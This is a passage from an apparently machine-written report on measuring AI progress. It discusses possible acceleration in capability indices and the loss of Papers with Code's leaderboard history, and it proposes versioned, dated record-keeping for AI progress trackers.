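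Tasks with many steps can have this effect. Suppose a model's accuracy on individual steps improves from 90 to 95 percent. Its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 12 to 36 percent on a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. The ECI is meant to allow for such differences through each benchmark's slope, but it estimates the slopes from the same scores and assumes that every benchmark follows the same type of curve.

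The mix of skills being tested may also have changed. Suppose models gain 10 points a year in maths and coding and 2 points in everything else. If maths and coding go from a quarter of the tests to three-quarters, the average gain doubles from 4 points a year to 8, even though no skill is improving faster than before.

The timing fits this objection well. None of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used came out between late November 2023 and 8 April 2024, and more than half came out afterwards. Many of the new ones test programming, maths or long computer tasks, the kinds of work that reasoning models do best. Benchmark makers and AI developers were both turning to these tasks, so the tests and the models did not change independently.

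METR's series may also be distorted in the same year. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than its 2-minute ones. In the copy of the series that accompanies Epoch AI's December analysis, the longest horizon rose from 9 minutes in November 2023 to 30 in October 2024, so the leading models were moving through that range. This cannot explain why the horizon then doubled about every four months from October 2024 to November 2025, because the tasks were by then getting harder again.

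WeirdML is a useful comparison because the mix of tasks is the same for all models. Epoch AI made a separate index from WeirdML's second version and found no acceleration, with a single straight line fitting best. One would expect this if changes in the tests had caused the bend in the other measures.

Epoch AI gives two other possible reasons. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show an acceleration.

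Epoch AI's maths index is evidence against the objection, because it accelerated even though Epoch calculated it from answers to individual questions, with a separate difficulty and slope for each. The index still combines easier and harder tests, so it does not rule out the objection completely. Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They estimated capabilities to be only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publish than on the others. That difference is about a fifth of a year's progress and is not statistically significant.

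Faster progress in maths and programming therefore most likely explains at least part of the bend. It is much less clear how far the speedup extended to other work. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, which also makes them convenient for training. Running old and new models on the same large, varied set of tasks would be a better test than comparing two indices that both changed their tasks over time.

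### A possible new acceleration in November 2026

The pace of progress on the index may now be changing again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had published a trend for reasoning models that gave about 168 for 9 November, with a 90 percent range of 164.4 to 173.9.

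Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a method that starts with wide assumptions about each unknown value and narrows them using benchmark scores. This gives better-justified ranges and the probability that one model is more capable than another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change also moved the index scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

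That shift is larger than the gap between 174 and the top of the September range, so the change of method alone could determine whether the new record counts as a signal. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's growing role in AI research could speed up progress, but they treat the score as a single data point.

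## 2025–2026: What AI progress trackers keep and what they lose

Papers with Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked the benchmark results they reported. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in July 2018, and Facebook AI bought it in December 2019, promising to keep it "neutral, open and free". Visitors started getting error messages on 24 and 25 July 2025. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had closed the site without notice, and within days its address redirected to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This chronology comes from *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a site that hopes to replace Papers with Code.

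Contributors lost material too. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud describes uploading datasets related to a 2019 challenge on bacteria, then finding no trace of them at Hugging Face and no message explaining what had happened.

Accounts of the site's size differ. Codesota gives a peak of 9,327 leaderboards and 5,628 datasets. A Coursera guide, citing Stojnic, gives 1,500 leaderboards. But Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, the main surviving copy, has about 15,000 datasets, 576,000 papers, and 300,000 links between papers and code. The lower figures are probably counts from earlier years that people kept repeating without the dates.

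### What the surviving files can reconstruct

The archive exists because Papers with Code had offered its data for download under a licence that lets anyone copy and republish it with credit. Hugging Face dates the files to the end of July. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), which used the archive's labels to collect papers on the same task, gives 29 July 2025. That is a few days after the site failed, so it may be the day somebody saved the files rather than the day Papers with Code last updated them.

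López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, write that the closure of Papers with Code destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including historical benchmark tables. The archive preserves the final tables but not most of their earlier versions. According to a copy of the project's instructions at Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, Papers with Code regenerated the files every day and offered them at fixed addresses, so each new file presumably replaced the last. The project's public code repository could have kept every version, but it contained links to the files instead of the files themselves, so it was only about 3 kilobytes in size.

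The format of the tables limits what anyone can learn from the final version. *sota extractor*, the documentation for the format, lists the fields for each score, including the model's name, the paper's title and date, links to code, and the results. It has no field for when somebody added the score to the site or changed it.

Suppose a paper from March 2021 reported a record score, and a volunteer added it to Papers with Code in November 2022. The final table gives only the March 2021 date. An analyst who cuts the table off at the end of 2021 will include the score, although it didn't appear on the leaderboard until almost a year later. Analysts can therefore use the archive for a quasi-real-time test of what the research literature contained, as long as the score was already in the first version of the paper. The archive cannot show what the leaderboard displayed on a given day, or any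 scores that editors deleted before July 2025, some of which may have been false alarms.

Older copies of Papers with Code give limited evidence of when scores were added. According to Codesota, the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a database of research results, imported data from the site in about 2021. Any score in that copy was on the site by then. If a score from a 2019 paper is missing from the copy, someone may have added it to the site later, or the import may have been incomplete. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of web pages, has some of the leaderboard pages, but only as they appeared on the days they were saved.

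In May 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face launched a new site under the old name, PapersWithCode. Rogge counted about 3,000 results after the first week and explained that AI adds results and labels to the papers people submit (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). This could fill in old results quickly. But unless the new site also records when each result went online, its tables will have the same gap as the old ones. A 2023 score added in 2026 will look as if the site's readers could have seen it in 2023.

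### Current practice at five trackers

No tracker in the table below has a complete public history, but some keep much more than others. The last column gives the date of the latest evidence for each row.

| Tracker | What later readers can recover | What they cannot | Evidence as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Full index tables from December 2025 and September 2026, scores on the old FrontierMath, and a dated list of changes to it | Any version of the index from 2024, because it did not exist yet | September 2026 |
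| METR | The dates on which it added models, and old and new scores for the 14 models it re-estimated in January 2026 | The February 2026 score for Claude Opus 4.6, from METR's current series | May 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis | Every score on its leaderboard on 6 July 2026, from an outsider's copy, and a notice of grading changes in August | The scores from its data service, without logging in | August 2026 |
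| LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena | Ratings that companies chose to publish | Ratings of versions that companies tested privately and withdrew | April 2025 |
| Hugging Face | Scores and evaluation dates for over 5,000 models on its old leaderboard | The dates on which developers made those models | January 2026 |

METR's 14 re-estimated models are valuable because readers can compare their scores on the two versions of the test, which they can't do for the other 19 models. Epoch AI's two index tables also share many models, so readers can compare those in the same way.

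Even a complete daily copy of the LMArena leaderboard would leave out the 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4, because their scores were not published. Staff at Meta and LMArena could have seen those scores.

Hugging Face now also has "official" leaderboards, which it assembles from result files in the models' own repositories. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that these leaderboards exclude models that aren't on Hugging Face, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. The files have a field that marks a result as verified. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reports that the company VIDRAFT checked 1,108 rows on 44 of these leaderboards in October 2026 and found that none had the mark. VIDRAFT's own model led 11 of the 44 leaderboards. An unmarked score may still be right, but a later reader cannot tell from the leaderboard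 whether anyone independent checked it.

### Replaying old leaderboards

Good records let researchers reconstruct a leaderboard exactly. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) studied rankings of AI models that predict series of numbers. One of these rankings, TIME, keeps its results in a public repository. The repository went through 45 states up to 31 October 2026, and in every one the order Sikder and Pillutla calculated matched the one displayed on the leaderboard. Anyone can now look up which model ranked first after each change.

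They also replayed a larger leaderboard, GIFT-Eval, and found that models could change places although nobody had retested them. GIFT-Eval ranks each model on 97 tests and sorts by the average rank, so a new entry pushes some models down on each test. In the week to 7 September 2026, three new entries arrived, with this effect on three older ones:

| Model | Average rank before | Average rank after |
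|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 |

Lower is better, so the order of the three reversed. A reading rule that fires when Falcon-Agent overtakes limix_moe would have fired that week, with no new evidence about either model. Over 141 updates, 20 pairs of models in the top ten swapped places in this way. Readers can recognise such changes only if the record includes the reason for them.

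A replay also needs the ranking formula that was in use on each date. GIFT-Eval ranked models by a different error measure until 5 August 2025, so applying today's formula to earlier results gives an order that no reader saw. Outsiders cannot recalculate the order on TS-Arena, another leaderboard, because its formula for updating ratings is unpublished. Several other leaderboards do not publish each model's result on each test.

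Even a full set of scores may leave out how the evaluators ran the models. Sikder and Pillutla list five settings that the leaderboards' files do not record, including how much past data each model received. When they gave four models only the last 512 observations instead of the usual longer history, errors rose by about 15 percent for two of them. The spread across GIFT-Eval's top ten is 12 percent. The uncertainty ranges for those increases start at about 4 percent, so the effect may be smaller than the spread, but it is large enough to matter when comparing an old score with a new one.

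Outsiders can also make their own copy. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, and Zhu needed scores that would not change during the analysis. Artificial Analysis's data service refused a request made without logging in, so on 6 July 2026 Zhu saved the public web page, which had results for 548 model configurations. Zhu then published the file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code calculated from its contents. Changing even one digit in the file would change the code, so anyone can check whether a copy matches the one used in the study.

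The third case shows why a record needs more than one date. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used Hugging Face's old leaderboard to measure how quickly small models were improving. The leaderboard's repository gave the date when Hugging Face evaluated each model, but not when its developer made it. The leaderboard opened in mid-2023, so a model from 2022 could have an evaluation date more than a year later.

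Puri estimated each missing date from the model's repository history, using the date a configuration file was first uploaded as the model's creation date. These dates agreed with the public announcements for the Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models. But a developer can replace a model without changing its address. If a model from September 2022 got a major upgrade in June 2023 and Hugging Face tested it in September 2023, Puri's method would date the upgraded model's ability to 2022. Puri thinks such cases are rare because developers usually release a big upgrade as a new model.

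Both dates are useful for measuring lead time. The creation date helps show when the capability arrived (A). The evaluation date is the earliest possible readable date (R) for the leaderboard's readers, because they could not have seen the score before then.

### A minimal record, based on ALFRED

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps past versions of economic data in ALFRED, a public archive. ALFRED stores each value with the period it describes and the first and last dates on which it was the current published figure. A user who picks a past date gets the data as they stood that day.

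A record with start and end dates is more compact than the economists' table, which has a column for every vintage. Croushore's *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (2008) follows the growth of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973 through 138 vintages. The government first put it at 0.8 percent and a month later at 0.4 percent. After ten more changes, it reached −0.2 percent in December 2003. The table needs 138 entries for this figure, while a record with start and end dates needs only one row for each change. The issue dates in the COVID-19 database serve the same purpose as those start and end dates.

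An AI tracker would need a few more fields, because its methods change more often than those of a statistical agency. A minimal record has the value, the date it describes, the dates between which it was the published value, its source, the version of the method, and the reason for the change. At the end of March 2026, the record of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon would have looked like this:

| Value | Model released | Published from | Replaced on | Source | Method | Reason |
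|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 289 minutes | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 29 Jan 2026 | METR's log | Version 1 | First measurement |
| 320 minutes | 24 Nov 2025 | 29 Jan 2026 | 3 Mar 2026 | METR's January post | Version 1.1 | New tasks and testing software |
| About 294 minutes | 24 Nov 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | – | METR's March correction | Version 1.1, corrected | Calculation error |

With the records of all models in a database table called "horizons", this query returns the series as it stood on 15 February 2026:

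```
SELECT model, value
FROM horizons
WHERE published_from <= '2026-02-15'
  AND (replaced_on > '2026-02-15' OR replaced_on IS NULL);
```

The query returns 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the date is changed to 15 December 2025, it returns nothing, because the model had been out for three weeks but had no published horizon. If the date is changed to 1 April 2026, it returns 294 minutes.

The second row of the record also preserves a signal that is missing from the corrected series. A rule with a five-hour threshold would have triggered on 29 January, when METR raised the model's horizon from 289 minutes to 320, but the March correction put the horizon back below 300.

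The format works only if the keepers never overwrite a row. When a value changes, they fill in the "replaced on" date and add a new row. When they withdraw a score, they fill in the date and the reason without adding a row. They should also use one time zone. Blanco's article is dated 21 October 2026 but describes an audit on 22 October. The page was last updated at 22:40 in a time zone three hours behind UTC, when it was already 22 October in UTC.

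A composite index produces more rows, since a single new score can change every model's value. An index of 200 models, recalculated weekly, would add at most 10,400 rows a year, which fit easily in a spreadsheet. Its makers should also save the benchmark scores and code for each version, so that others can find out why a value changed.

Trackers can use existing tools for part of this. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public database for AI test results, with software that checks new entries and converts results from other formats. It covers results from leaderboards, papers and people's own test runs. If trackers used it for the details of each test and added publication dates as ALFRED does, researchers could combine the trackers' histories without retyping them.

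### Obstacles to keeping records

Private test sets are less of a problem than they seem, because a benchmark's makers can have good reason to hide the questions and still publish the scores, the dates and the numbers of the questions a model got right. They can also publish a hash of the test set, so that an auditor with access can later confirm that nobody changed it. Hugging Face has shown that outsiders can also work with hidden tests. Rogge and Jibbscript (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, ran six open models on a private engineering benchmark from Google and kept the whole process, including the logs, on the company's servers.

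Retired models are harder to deal with. Anyone with a copy of a downloadable model can run it again years later, and Sikder and Pillutla reproduced the published GIFT-Eval scores of two such models almost exactly. A model available only through its developer's service can disappear, or change while keeping its name. The best protection is to save its answers. If someone later finds mistakes in a benchmark's answer key, the saved answers can be regraded without running the model. This would have helped with MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Saved answers do not help when a tracker adds new tasks, as METR did in January 2026, because the old model never attempted them.

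Whether outsiders may copy and republish a tracker's data depends on its licence. The open licence at Papers with Code allowed Hugging Face to republish everything after Meta left. Epoch AI's data on notable models is also licensed for copying with credit. Economists have had more trouble, and Croushore complains that many people who built collections of old data vintages shared them only within their own group.

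Most of the cost of keeping a history is labour. Storing a few thousand rows a year costs almost nothing, but somebody has to write down the reason for each change the same day. Reconstructing the history later takes far more work, as Croushore and Stark found when they spent years recovering old economic figures. Retesting old models under a new method also costs money, so Epoch AI retested only the strongest ones after correcting a FrontierMath problem.

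Dependence on one owner is the most serious obstacle, because it can undo all the other work at once. Papers with Code had a rich owner, a public promise and a partnership with the main repository of machine-learning papers, and it still closed without warning. Its archive and its revival are now both at Hugging Face, so the field again relies on a single company. López-Moreno and colleagues want journals and conference proceedings to record which results others have verified, since these publications are less likely to disappear. Croushore observes that many data collections end when the researcher who built them moves on, and that lasting ones need the support of an institution. Support from two institutions is better still. He credits the rivalry between the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis with speeding up the development of American archives, and both banks make their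 data available to everyone.

### What a web archive can prove

When a tracker has kept no records, copies in a web archive are often the only evidence of what it displayed. A saved page showing a score is good evidence that the score was public by the date the page was saved. For example, Puri cites a copy of OpenAI's price list from 16 April 2023 for the early price of GPT-4, $120 per million output tokens. OpenAI had released the model 33 days earlier, on 14 March. The copy shows that the price was public by 16 April, but not when OpenAI first posted it.

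Two archived copies of a page can narrow down when a score was posted. If a leaderboard has no score for a model on 3 March and has one on 21 March, that score went up during those 18 days, though it might have been public earlier in a paper or on social media. A different score could also have appeared on 8 March and been gone by 12 March without showing up in either copy, so an archive with long gaps will miss some false alarms.

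Many leaderboards are hard to archive because the page loads its scores from a separate file. The archive may have missed that file or saved it on another day, so an old page can appear with newer scores. Archives also sometimes remove pages at the owner's request, so a missing copy is weak evidence that a page did not exist.

A hash of a private copy shows that the file has not changed since somebody calculated the hash, but not when that was or whether the file came from the tracker's website. Zhu recorded saving the analysis plan at 14:18 UTC, the leaderboard at 15:17 and the first results at 15:23, and acknowledges that these times come from the computer's own records, which are weaker evidence than an independent registry's timestamp. Trackers can avoid the problem by depositing each new version of their data with an outside archive on the day they publish it.
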